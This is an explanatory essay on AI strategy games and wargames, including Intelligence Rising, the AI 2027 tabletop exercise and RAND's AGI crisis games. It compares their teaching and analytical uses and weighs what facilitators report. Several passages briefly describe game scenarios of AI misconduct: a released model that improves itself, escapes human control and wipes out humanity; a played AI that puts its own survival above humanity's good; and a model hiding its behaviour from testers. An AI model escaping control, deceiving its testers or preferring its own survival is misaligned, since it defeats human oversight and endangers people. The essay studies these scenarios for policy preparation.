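# AI strategy games for teaching and for analysis, and what playing them does to participants

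## What AI strategy games are and what they are for

In an AI strategy game, people play governments, companies or other actors and make decisions about advanced AI over a simulated period. Think tanks, universities, charities and government agencies run these games for students, AI laboratory staff and officials. Some organisers want the players to learn or believe something new. Others want information to give to people who did not play, and many want both from the same game.

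TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris of Intelligence Rising, one of the oldest games of this type. Twelve former government officials, academics and AI researchers formed teams and raced to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all kinds of intellectual work. In the simulated year 2026, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Research breakthroughs then brought human-level systems within reach by 2027. No team spent anything on safety research that turn, and the moderator warned that an AI catastrophe would come sooner or later if they carried on like this. Eventually one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped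 human control and wiped out humanity.

A standard session of the game lasts about four hours and has four to twelve players, with each round simulating two years. These figures come from *Intelligence Rising*, a guide from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge research centre where the game originated. Discussion follows the last turn. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes this discussion in an early version of the game. The facilitator revealed whatever had stayed secret during play, and the players then judged how far their roles had met their goals and recorded any disagreement with how their actions had turned out.

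### Basic terms

AI strategy games take most of their vocabulary from military wargaming. *Forging Wargamers* (Bae, 2022) cites Peter Perla, who wrote a standard work on the subject. Perla defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in an artificial setting, where people make decisions and then have to respond to the consequences. The definition doesn't require a war or a map, so it also covers games about trade negotiations or races between companies.

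A **tabletop exercise** is a discussion-based game, usually lasting hours, in which players respond to an unfolding scenario. A **seminar game** is similar. Players talk through a problem, alone or in teams, under few formal rules, and organisers of AI games often use the two names interchangeably. A **matrix game** has a more structured discussion. *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, a teaching guide from Future of Security, describes a sequence of this type in which a player announces an action and argues why it should work, someone argues why it might fail, an umpire decides what happens, and the group updates the situation before the next move.

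The umpire is responsible for **adjudication**, which means deciding what follows from players' actions, by rules, dice, expert judgment or a mixture. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes a large-scale example, the customary procedure at the US Naval War College: players write orders, a separate staff carries them out as competent subordinates would, and experts determine the results of combat before the next turn. Most AI strategy games have no such staff. One **facilitator** runs the game, tells players what happens and often settles the results alone. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes in the early, loosely structured games at Cambridge depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of how the world works.

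The **debrief** is the discussion after play in which players and facilitators say what happened and what it means. An **after-action report** is a written account of the game for readers who may not have seen it, with observations and often recommendations. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the military uses AAR for both "after action review", which is a debrief, and "after action report".

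### Where the product of a game ends up

A simple way to tell what a game is for is to look at what it produces and for whom. A **teaching game** changes what its players know, believe or can do, while an **analysis game** produces information for people who did not play, such as a scenario, a hypothesis or a tested plan.

OpAnalytics' *Analysis*, a guide to seminar war games, makes almost the same distinction. If organisers only need participants to remember the game, they may need little analysis. If they want to use the results beyond that group, for instance as evidence for or against a course of action, they need to collect substantial data and write a report. The guide recommends a written plan that links events in the scenario to the material note-takers must gather. Organisers have to make this plan before play, because a scenario with no event on an issue will yield no data on it.

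The Paris session shows why outsiders need much more information than the players. The players knew that the American team had chosen the export ban and that the heightened danger to Taiwan was the moderator's ruling. Someone who later reads that "export controls led to the brink of war" knows neither. To interpret that claim, the reader must learn who played, what the organisers had told them, which events came from the players and which from the facilitator or the rules, and whether other groups reached the same outcome. TIME points out that the people behind Intelligence Rising expect very powerful AI within a few years, think it highly likely to be dangerous, and have built the rules on that view. This view is course content when the game is used for teaching, but in a finding it is an assumption that the reader must be able to separate from what the players contributed.

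Teaching games need some records too. OpAnalytics advises organisers of training games to log activity and collect feedback, because a useful debrief depends on it. But analytical games record far more. Global 21, a recent game at the Naval War College for the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, ran for nine 20-hour days with over 700 participants. Compton and colleagues report that its analysts fed several streams of game data into an AI system during play, kept the system's findings separate from those of the human analysts, and then compared the two.

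Analysis requires good records, but records alone are not enough. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists teaching, exploration and analysis as the three main applications of wargaming, so it uses "analysis" more narrowly than the broad definition above. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* is stricter, calling a game analytic only if the designers control the variables, run it often enough for statistics and test specific hypotheses. Most of the self-described analytic games its authors had reviewed fell short of this, largely for lack of money and time. A game run once can still produce something useful to outsiders if its sponsor asks for the right thing. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to generate areas for future study, and focused ones tend to generate hypotheses. RAND's *How Can Wargaming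 Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?* (2020) states that wargames explore possible scenarios and do not predict the future. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, says their value lies in explaining how and why players reached an outcome.

Teaching games have their own quality problem, because they can leave players with lasting but false lessons. James Sterrett, who directs simulation education at a US Army staff college, writes in his foreword to Bae's volume that players remember pivotal decisions for the rest of their lives, which is an advantage only if what they remember is true. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs the Center for Gaming at RAND, an American policy research institute, warns that in open role-playing games players may learn wrong things that the play deeply reinforces. The instructor cannot listen to every conversation to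 check what players tell each other. Bartels recommends correction and assessment after the game, so a teaching game depends on its debrief much as an analysis game depends on its records.

### Four kinds of policy game, and how teaching differs

Bartels also sorts games for policy research into four kinds, according to the information each should provide. There are AI examples of all four, though some fit only loosely.

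*System exploration* games gather what experts believe about a poorly understood problem and combine it into a shared picture of the problem's parts and how they connect. Tsunami, a game about how AGI could affect relations between states, comes close to this type. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes the game's purpose as exploring the uncertainties AGI might bring and beginning to clarify the dynamics behind its geopolitical impact. System exploration games naturally produce an account of what might matter, without estimating how much.

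*Alternative conditions* games repeat a situation with something changed, to see whether decisions change with it. The War on the Rocks article describes one in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the states went through a crisis and avoided war. In the second, one side had tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again backed away. In the third, that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. The objective seems to have made the difference, but each version was run only a few times. The article acknowledges that these runs cannot distinguish this explanation from a rival one, that AI models lean towards escalation because of the texts they learned from.

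In *innovation* games, players come up with options that nobody has proposed yet. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players facing an economic crisis caused by AI propose the capabilities and response plans they wish had been in place beforehand. Bartels argues, however, that innovation comes from running a game many times with variations, while a permanent research staff works on the results between runs.

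*Evaluation* games judge a plan, a concept or a tool against some standard. The nearest AI example evaluates a tool. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, defence attachés from NATO countries played an Arctic scenario against an AI-run Russia. The attachés and experts on Russia who had not played then assessed whether the AI's behaviour was consistent with recognisable Russian strategic practice. The institute makes clear that the standard was expert opinion about Russia, since no Russian officials were available for comparison. An evaluation game about AI policy would judge something like a government's plan for an AI emergency.

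Teaching differs from all four in what counts as success. A system map, a comparison, a list of options and a verdict can all be written down and sent to someone who wasn't there. A teaching game works if its players leave with knowledge or skills they lacked before. It can do this without producing any written notes, and even an excellent report would not show that it had.

### Knowledge, rehearsal, awareness, persuasion

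"Education" covers at least four purposes that organisers of teaching games have, which require different tests.

One purpose of these games is to convey *knowledge*. CSER says Intelligence Rising aims, among other things, to give policy staff and students key lessons from the research literature on AI governance. An organiser can check whether participants have learned these lessons by asking questions that have right answers.

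*Rehearsal of a procedure* is practice for people who may have to carry it out for real. In June 2024 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, brought more than 50 AI experts from governments and companies to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a simulated AI security incident. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the four-hour exercise dealt with how government and industry can share information about threats. The right test of the exercise is whether information moves faster next time. The essay *Rehearsing the Future* makes the broader claim that tabletop exercises build "muscle memory" for judgment under uncertainty, which is much harder to measure because there is no fixed procedure to get right.

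*Awareness of a risk* means that, after playing, a player can name a danger and describe how it might come about, however likely they think it is. *Persuasion* means that the organiser hopes to move players towards a particular belief or policy. The two are hard to separate in practice. CSER wants radically transformative AI and its risks to "feel more plausible" to policy teams and students. That could happen because players have understood a mechanism, or because they have spent four hours inside a vivid story. The aim in Paris was more openly persuasive. The organisers had come, in TIME's words, to communicate urgency, and the moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, hoped that players would leave with a "visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong.

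Organisers can legitimately try to persuade officials of a danger they believe in, but where informed people disagree, as they did on this subject, there is no agreed answer to check players' conclusions against. Dean Ball, who had worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told TIME that most people in the administration probably thought the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was overblown. If an official with that view comes out of a game worried, the organiser has persuaded them but has not necessarily taught them anything.

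Organisers usually combine these aims with one another and with analysis. CSER's third stated function for Intelligence Rising is to study how its audiences think about AI development, so the people being taught are also research subjects. Avin and colleagues say the primary purposes of their game are to train professionals and to explore possible futures.

### From Oxford and Cambridge to governments and laboratories

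These games have a short history. In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and took part in a three-person role-play about AI futures, which CSER says "did not end well". He then began running his own games, and by early 2020 he and his colleagues had held over 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each.

Avin and colleagues argued that role-play suits AI because AI meets the conditions under which other scholars had recommended the method: outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, nobody has a clear list of the available choices, large organisations may have to work together, and both big changes and conflict are to be expected. However, the free-form games produced so many different stories that Avin and colleagues found it difficult to see patterns in them, so they started on a more structured version with fixed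 roles in the American and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent. This work became Intelligence Rising, and a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over its development in 2022. Its players have included people from leading AI laboratories and successive groups of doctoral students. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) describe it in the journal *Futures*.

Meanwhile, governments had also begun to play. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US National Security Adviser, started classified planning for the possible arrival of AGI. He told TIME that officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out the moves they expected the US and China to make against each other. The 2024 CISA exercise also included AI companies.

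From 2025 the number of games grew quickly:

- The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation in which players assessed ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, as IST's *Responding to the Unknown* recounts.
- The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a tabletop exercise in which one participant plays the AI systems themselves.
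- RAND built a platform for two-hour crisis games about AGI. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, published an after-action report on four runs of one of them, a robot insurgency.
- RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila took a game about AI-enabled cyberattacks to senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

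*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which fifteen to twenty officials at a time played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were now exploiting. According to the report, the exercises were designed to help senior officials engage practically with emerging AI risks, which is a teaching purpose. The report also presents what the officials said as findings and lists priorities for governments preparing for a crisis.

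## How the purpose shapes the design

Much of the evidence on how purpose shapes an AI strategy game comes from designers writing about their own work. Their accounts are more reliable on what they chose and why than on whether it worked. Avin and colleagues say that planning a game starts with its objective, which may be training, education, exploring futures or a mix. Intelligence Rising has always had a mixed objective, so it is useful for seeing where the purposes conflict.

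### The rules of Intelligence Rising

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the game that three facilitators ran 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. In a set of player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, each team has scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget, which it uses to take actions.

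Every turn, each team takes two policy actions and decides what its AI researchers will work on. A policy action can be anything the players think of, such as a new law, a hack or a trade deal. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then works out the results of all the moves together. The designers capped policy actions at two to make players ration their attention.

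Research follows a technology tree, a chart on which earlier advances unlock later ones. The tree has two lanes, one for language and modelling the world, the other for reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. On the slides, advances bring rewards such as talent from a first general language model, budget from a text-completion product, and soft power from automated propaganda. Advances can also bring "concerns", harms the designers wrote in advance and players can try to reduce. The fourth and highest level leads to AGI, or to a broad set of specialised AI services with comparable effects on society.

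Teams may keep moves secret, and the facilitator settles those privately, but according to the slides, at least one of the two policy actions must be public. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice to see whether an action works, and a 5 or a 6 is a success. If one success is enough, three dice succeed about 70 percent of the time, so even a well-resourced plan fails fairly often.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", but also consider it useful for exploring futures because players can try almost anything. Open policy actions can produce a treaty or a sabotage plan that the designers never imagined. The argument is weaker for the technology tree, because the designers wrote every step of it. The game can therefore generate far more ideas about how governments and companies might respond to AI than about how AI itself will develop.

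### The pace of AI progress

The designers of an AI game decide how fast the AI improves, which limits how players can respond. Avin and colleagues gave several reasons for choosing a fast timeline. They doubted that they could run a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. They argued that role-play works best when effects are large and uncertain, and that a fast timeline makes the session more engaging and dramatic. They also thought that if AI might transform society within decades, decision-makers needed to prepare. They did not give as a reason that fast progress is the most likely outcome, and they acknowledged that experts disagree sharply about it.

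Gruetzemacher and colleagues are more explicit about the teaching motive. They made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would conclude that real progress might be fast. They add that real progress then came closer to the game's pace than they had expected.

That makes the lesson look better in hindsight, but it adds little to the game's value as evidence. The designers chose the pace for its effect on players, so a government team may run out of time simply because of that choice. They also set up the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early, and then saw governments fall behind in most sessions.

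An analysis game needs either a pace that its designers can defend as a best estimate or several paces, so that readers can see which results depend on speed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on one of RAND's crisis games about AGI, provides some evidence that speed matters a great deal. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting edge wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. A designer who sets the timeline or defines AGI for the players therefore partly determines what they recommend.

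The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise takes its pace from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and superhuman systems arrive by the end of 2027. According to the group's *About Us* page, play begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, and China has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and can run its own copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last period in the scenario that is anywhere near a robust prediction, and because it expects governments to consider extreme moves only after that point.

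This is a sensible way to start a four-hour session, since it skips the years in which players would have little to decide. But according to the same page, experience from more than a dozen tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, which now sets the pace of the exercise. Most runs end with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, but because the scenario and the exercise have shaped each other, this result cannot count as independent support for the scenario. The runs can still show what people do once they accept its premises. That is closer to the group's own claim that the runs have helped its members and many participants think about how AGI might go.

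### Who plays

Intelligence Rising reached most of its players through groups that asked for a session. The 43 games break down as follows:

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
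| Other | 3 |

All five conferences were gatherings of the effective altruism community, a movement in which many people work on AI risk or worry about it. The games at these conferences had 20 to 60 players each, while the others usually had 8 to 12. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that bookings came by word of mouth and that players were mostly from circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. Almost half the games took place in the United Kingdom. In at least 10 games, most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so.

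This list is fine for teaching, since a teacher can pitch the session to whoever attends. The main worry is that a game meant to raise awareness of AI risk may mostly reach people who are already aware of it. The players' expertise helps with exploration, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say it makes their actions and the resulting stories more realistic. But an analyst who wants to know what governments would do needs players who resemble the people in government, or at least a clear account of how they differ. Eight students who have read the same books about AI risk may agree because of the books or because the situation leaves little choice.

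Players also know some roles much better than others. Avin and colleagues found that many people had some idea of what an American president cares about, while far fewer knew what the head of an AI laboratory does. A good facilitator can use this gap to teach. In an analysis game, the gap means the laboratory's behaviour comes largely from a briefing sheet or the facilitator's hints.

The list of roles also shapes the story. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer's essay, discusses *The Endgame*, a game by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 players. An early version had a European Union team, but that team's players reportedly found little to do, and Phoenix dropped it. The essay warns that a game with only two states may presuppose conflict between them. Intelligence Rising has this problem too, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that a few companies and states do hold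 most of the power over AI. They still think a game with many more actors would be prudent. Four teams are enough to teach how a race works, but an analyst studying whether other countries could stop one would have to include those countries in the game.

### What counts as winning

The online version of Intelligence Rising added formal victory conditions. According to the player slides, a team wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative technology. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or anyone develops such a technology without sufficient safety measures.

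These rules teach a dilemma efficiently. Each team has a reason to hurry, but if any team hurries too much, all of them suffer. A new player can understand this in minutes and then spend two hours learning how hard the dilemma is to escape.

An analyst has to treat the same rules as a possible cause of whatever happens. If the slides tell players that a three-point lead wins, players who race for a lead are partly following instructions. In the nuclear crisis games that War on the Rocks describes, the strikes came only once one side had a set objective. The article contrasts this with work by the researcher Kenneth Payne, who found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of his simulations. His design differed in at least two ways. His players had specified goals and chose from a menu of actions, while players in the first two versions of the crisis games set their own goals and made free moves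 throughout. War on the Rocks acknowledges that this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

One possible solution is to have no victory conditions. The megagame essay says this "feels more 'scientific'", but rejects it because players would find the game less satisfying. It instead proposes giving each faction specific goals, with everyone else losing if the AI achieves its own. Removing victory conditions would not solve the problem entirely, because players also get goals from their role descriptions. An analyst can write the goals down and keep them the same in every run, or change them deliberately and see what else changes.

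### Who decides what happens

Teaching games benefit from a facilitator with wide discretion. Players propose actions no rulebook anticipates, the session has to keep moving, and a good facilitator can slow down when the group is close to an important point. Intelligence Rising uses dice and a technology tree, but it still depends on the facilitator to interpret policy actions and narrate their consequences.

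Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators handled some matters differently, including what happens when a government nationalises a company and how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. The system's safety can decide whether everyone loses, so a count of catastrophes across the 43 games would partly reflect how each facilitator ran the game. The facilitators also shared lessons between games, which probably improved the teaching but means that their impressions are not three independent observations. They had also helped design the game and, according to the paper, pushed narratives in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly.

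The standard remedy in wargaming is to leave adjudication to people with no other part in the game, often called a white cell. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this helps when a game needs objectivity, or when players might doubt the facilitator. It takes extra staff and time, and a small teaching game may not need it. But doubt about the facilitator can also spoil a lesson. In *The Endgame*, players could declare almost any action, subject to the game master's discretion, and the essay describes how hard it was to guess what he would allow. It recommends limiting actions with explicit resources such as computing power, talent and capital. A commenter on the essay, who had also played an AI Futures game, wished that either game had responded faithfully to players' creative strategies, but both depended on the game master's quick improvised calls.

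The AI Futures exercise uses dice to decide one especially contested matter, what the AI values. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people and a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team. Before play he rolled the dice and got an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to pick. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and his character grew more capable as the rounds passed.

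Deciding the AI's values by a roll has two advantages for teaching. It fits the organisers' view that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its makers want, and the facilitator does not have to impose a villain. The roll is less suited to analysis, because each session includes only one and the designers still chose the possible results and their odds, which a reader needs to know. An analyst who wanted to know how much the AI's values affect the ending would assign the values deliberately and run many sessions with each.

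Some designers restrict players to a fixed list of moves instead, which makes results easier to compare and count but prevents players from doing anything the designer left out. *Snow Globe* (2025) describes an AI system meant to ease this trade-off. Earlier attempts to automate wargames mostly gave players predefined actions, while Snow Globe uses large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to respond to whatever a player writes. It can also introduce unexpected events in response to play. Automation makes open-ended games much easier to repeat, but the analyst has to check the model's output as carefully as a human facilitator's judgment.

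### Exploring, and running experiments

A class can learn something from a single session, and the next class can play a different version. CSER says Intelligence Rising has five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play and an educational board game. This variety suits teaching but makes sessions harder to compare for analysis. In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree" to reflect new research on how to govern advanced AI. This gave players more up-to-date material to learn from, but games with the policy tree were no longer comparable with the older ones, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the newer games out of their analysis.

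How much repetition an analysis game needs depends on what its sponsor wants to learn. Tsunami, RAND's exploratory game, is about national leaders who have to bring AGI into their societies amid economic, military and cultural challenges. RAND draws lessons from both developing and playing the game, about how nations might behave and how to design games of this kind. This is reasonable for exploration, because designers have to say which parts of the problem matter and how they connect, which gives readers something to criticise before anyone plays. Players may then find a connection that the designers missed, which is useful even if it comes up in only one session.

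A game for exploration can share many features with one for teaching, including open moves, a broad scenario and a facilitator who follows the players' ideas. This helps explain why the designers of Intelligence Rising can plausibly claim that it serves both purposes. An experiment needs nearly the opposite design, in which the analyst changes one thing, holds everything else as steady as possible, and repeats the game until chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference in results.

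Few games meet that standard. The 2026 War on the Rocks article found that most self-described analytic wargames lacked an adequate measure of statistical significance, an account of errors and biases, and enough control baselines. A control baseline is a set of runs without the change under study, which is needed to tell what the change did. The article explains why these are hard to provide. Players' backgrounds are hard to assess, their physical and mental state varies from day to day, and different adjudicators add further variation. Games also push people towards action, although real governments often do nothing. Controlling for all of this with human players would take more runs than even a well-funded project can afford.

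The article's proposals for human games are modest: simpler designs, a specific hypothesis, several groups of players, and less room for adjudicators' biases. AI players can complete hundreds of runs in hours, while human games manage dozens over months. But repetition only averages out errors that vary between runs, and doesn't remove a bias they all share. The article compares a biased model to a butcher with a thumb on the scale, who can weigh the meat a hundred times and get a very precise wrong answer. Human games have the same problem. If one facilitator runs every session on the belief that AI progress will be fast, the results of a hundred sessions will be consistent but will all rest on that assumption.

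RAND's other AGI games fall between exploration and experiment. In the four robot insurgency runs that Smith and colleagues wrote up, players acted as a National Security Council committee and recommended how the American government should respond. Repeating one scenario lets RAND see whether different groups notice the same problem, but four runs are too few to estimate how often officials would notice it. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* presents its hundreds of simulations as preparation for policymakers, industry leaders and others, while Girven calls the reports on them a growing body of evidence on how people reason under extreme technological uncertainty. The total number of sessions matters for preparation, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many sessions used the same scenario and rules with comparable players.

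### Records and the debrief

After each game of Intelligence Rising, the organisers encouraged the facilitator to fill in a documentation form. The form covered who had played, what the facilitator had changed, and what happened in the early, middle, late and final stages. Facilitators also rated how prominent eleven themes had been, including agreements, military threats and espionage. Over the four years they completed forms for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games they also wrote a report for the client.

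Skipping the facilitator's form doesn't affect players, but it deprives analysts of most of the evidence about that game. For the other 26 games, the study had to rely largely on memory, helped in some cases by a client report, and people tend to remember dramatic endings better than dull ones. To reduce this problem, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, give each facilitator the forms from their own games. The three facilitators then wrote down their answers separately before grouping them together. This keeps one person's recollections from dominating at the start, but it can't replace the missing records.

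Teaching and analysis can share the debrief more easily than any other part of the design. Avin and colleagues use it to help players absorb what they have learned and to challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. They say they stress the game's bias towards fast progress in every debrief. This disclosure is essential for teaching, because players who have just played through a ten-year race in an afternoon need to hear that the designers chose the speed. An analyst also needs players' individual written answers before the group starts talking, because once the facilitator has explained the lesson, players may repeat it out of politeness, which is a demand effect.

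### One scenario designed twice

Suppose an organiser wants to use a scenario in which a company has trained an AI model that can do most of its researchers' work. Early tests hint that the model is hiding some of its behaviour. A foreign rival is a few months behind, and the government must decide whether to delay the model's release by three months for further tests.

The organiser could use this scenario to teach officials why competition discourages safety testing. It could also test a hypothesis: that governments are less likely to order the delay when the rival is close behind. The two versions might look like this:

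| Choice | To teach | To test the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | A rival two months behind, so that the pressure is obvious | Two months in half the runs and twelve in the other half |
| Players | One ministry's staff, with some playing the company | Groups from one defined population, given a lead time by lot |
| Goals | A shared loss if an unsafe model gets out | The same neutral role descriptions in every run, with no scores |
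| Adjudication | The facilitator improvises and picks the moment to reveal the model's fault | The same script in every run, with no consequences before the decision |
| Runs | One | Dozens |
| Records | A log for use in the debrief | Each player's private choice and reasons, then the group's decision |
| Debrief | Straight after play, starting with the lesson | After players hand in written answers |

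The teaching version can't test the hypothesis because every player faces the same two-month gap, which leaves nothing to compare it with. The test version would make a dull class, since half the groups would face little pressure and the facilitator could not follow up a clever idea without spoiling the comparison. The test version would work better as what wargamers call a decision game, in which players read a prompt, make a choice and answer questions about their reasons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that such games take one or two hours, often need no adjudication, and work online without much loss of data quality.

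The number of runs is the hardest conflict to resolve. Suppose that 70 percent of groups would order the delay with a twelve-month lead, and 30 percent with a two-month lead. Experimenters commonly accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. A standard approximation for the number of groups needed at each lead time is then

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

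where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. With 0.7 and 0.3 this gives about 21 groups for each lead time, or 42 runs, roughly what Intelligence Rising managed in four years. If the true proportions were 60 and 40 percent, the organiser would need about 190 runs. Larger groups don't help much, because people who discuss a decision together influence one another, and their shared decision counts as one observation.

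The two versions can still share the background research, the account of who has legal power to delay a release, the role descriptions and the note-takers' template. An organiser with enough groups can also combine them in a single session. The opening round follows the script, and players write down their decisions before anyone hears a consequence. The facilitator then takes over and runs the rest as a teaching game, with a full debrief at the end. Only the opening decision counts as data for the hypothesis, so the facilitator must not reveal the intended lesson until the players have handed in their answers.

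## What facilitators and players report

Most of the evidence on how AI strategy games affect players comes from facilitators' write-ups of what they noticed, organisers' summaries of what participants concluded, and accounts that players post online, often within days. In 2020, Avin and colleagues reported a preliminary finding that role-play was a promising way to train people to think about the effects of AI and about strategic mistakes they could still avoid. Their project has since run dozens more games, but the main published evidence on how those games affected players is still the facilitators' own account.

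### What facilitators noticed in players

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Intelligence Rising can change players' beliefs a great deal. They report that players become able to discuss radically transformative AI, the game's term for AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. They also report that players grow humbler about their plans and gain insight into other actors, and that players' concerns tend to move from privacy and bias to catastrophe during a session. The facilitators describe all of these observations as impressions.

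The claim about humility is the easiest to make precise. In the journal version of the study, Gruetzemacher and Avin write that participants generally arrive with some confidence in their beliefs about AI progress, and that the game leads them to appreciate how uncertain it is. If so, a player's range of plausible dates for AGI should widen. The game's deliberately fast pace should also make those dates earlier. A player who leaves convinced that AGI is three years away has learned that progress could be fast, but not how uncertain its timing is. That player and one whose range widened might both tell the facilitator that the game had opened their eyes.

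Insight into other actors is harder to judge, because a facilitator can see that a player has become fluent in a role but not whether the portrayal is accurate. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and they were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Gruetzemacher and Avin doubt that players' confidence is a good indicator of their accuracy. Players who negotiate with "China" may therefore learn more about how other Westerners imagine China.

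Players' concerns shift from privacy and bias to catastrophe partly because the game presents its problems in that order. Early advances on the technology tree bring harms such as automated propaganda, and the last level brings AGI, so players who respond sensibly to each problem as it arises will be worrying about catastrophe by the end. They are also playing a role, and someone who feared catastrophe as a president in the last round may leave with the same priorities as before. Not all players make the shift. In the games that Gruetzemacher and Avin describe, some players on government teams were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons when companies were already pursuing radically transformative AI.

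Over the four years of games, later groups arrived knowing more about AI risk and played their roles more confidently. The facilitators say this focused the games on the harder problems of racing and coordination. A facilitator's overall impression therefore combines the reactions of newcomers with those of people who had followed the debate for years. Politeness probably also makes the feedback more positive, since few players will tell a host after four hours that they learned nothing.

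Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced a separate study by Mani and colleagues that was meant to provide better evidence through surveys and interviews with participants. The 2025 journal version still called these evaluations forthcoming, and as of October 2026 the study does not appear to have been published. Until it is, nobody outside the project can say what share of Intelligence Rising's players changed their minds, or whether anyone asked them what they thought before they played.

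### How the facilitators changed their own minds

The facilitators describe their own changes of belief in more detail than those of their players. Their largest change was that, over years of running the game, they became significantly more worried that a race for AI could lead to direct military conflict. They reason that the first state to get radically transformative AI will gain, or at least appear to gain, a decisive advantage. Unless a treaty already protects other states' autonomy, a rival will see the system's release as a threat to its existence, and the state in second place may feel justified in attacking before the release. Gruetzemacher and Avin report that in "quite a few games" the state in second place did attack to stop the leader.

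Over time, the facilitators also became more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement guarantees the autonomy of Western states, although they live in the UK and the US and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. Players in the role of the Chinese government tended to put at least as much effort into making AI safe as those playing the US, while those playing companies usually behaved worst. The facilitators concluded that losing a race but keeping one's autonomy and values is far better than a global catastrophe.

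These reports are candid, and those who hold the view about China had no obvious reason to want to reach it. But the facilitators had written the rules and judged the moves, so some of what they learned from the games was what they had put into them. Luck is the clearest example. Even if the players agree to slow down, verify the agreement and keep to it, a die roll typically still decides whether the AI is safe. Gruetzemacher and Avin say that running so many games taught them to respect the role arbitrary factors can play, and they call it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to dice. Both views may be right, but the dice were a design choice, so they can't be evidence for either.

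The fear of war has a similar problem. A state will attack to prevent the release of an AI system only if it knows the release is close and believes the system will be decisive. The game makes both fairly plain, since players can see which step on the technology tree leads to AGI and the rules let a team win by developing it. One player who ran China in an early session thought this was unrealistic, because it would be less obvious to real political leaders that a company was building something that would take over the world. The game can't show whether leaders who are unsure what a rival has would hesitate or panic sooner.

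Rulings also helped China look like the safer winner. The facilitator usually let the Chinese team nationalise its technology company easily, but required extra checks when the American team tried, to represent opposition in Congress or legal challenges from the company. Gruetzemacher and Avin observe that China had more success in developing safe AI, largely because it could nationalise its companies most easily. The rulings are a defensible picture of the two political systems, but this explanation repeats what they built into the game. The rest of the case for China's caution depends on how the players, who were mostly Western and many of whom already cared about AI safety, chose to portray Beijing.

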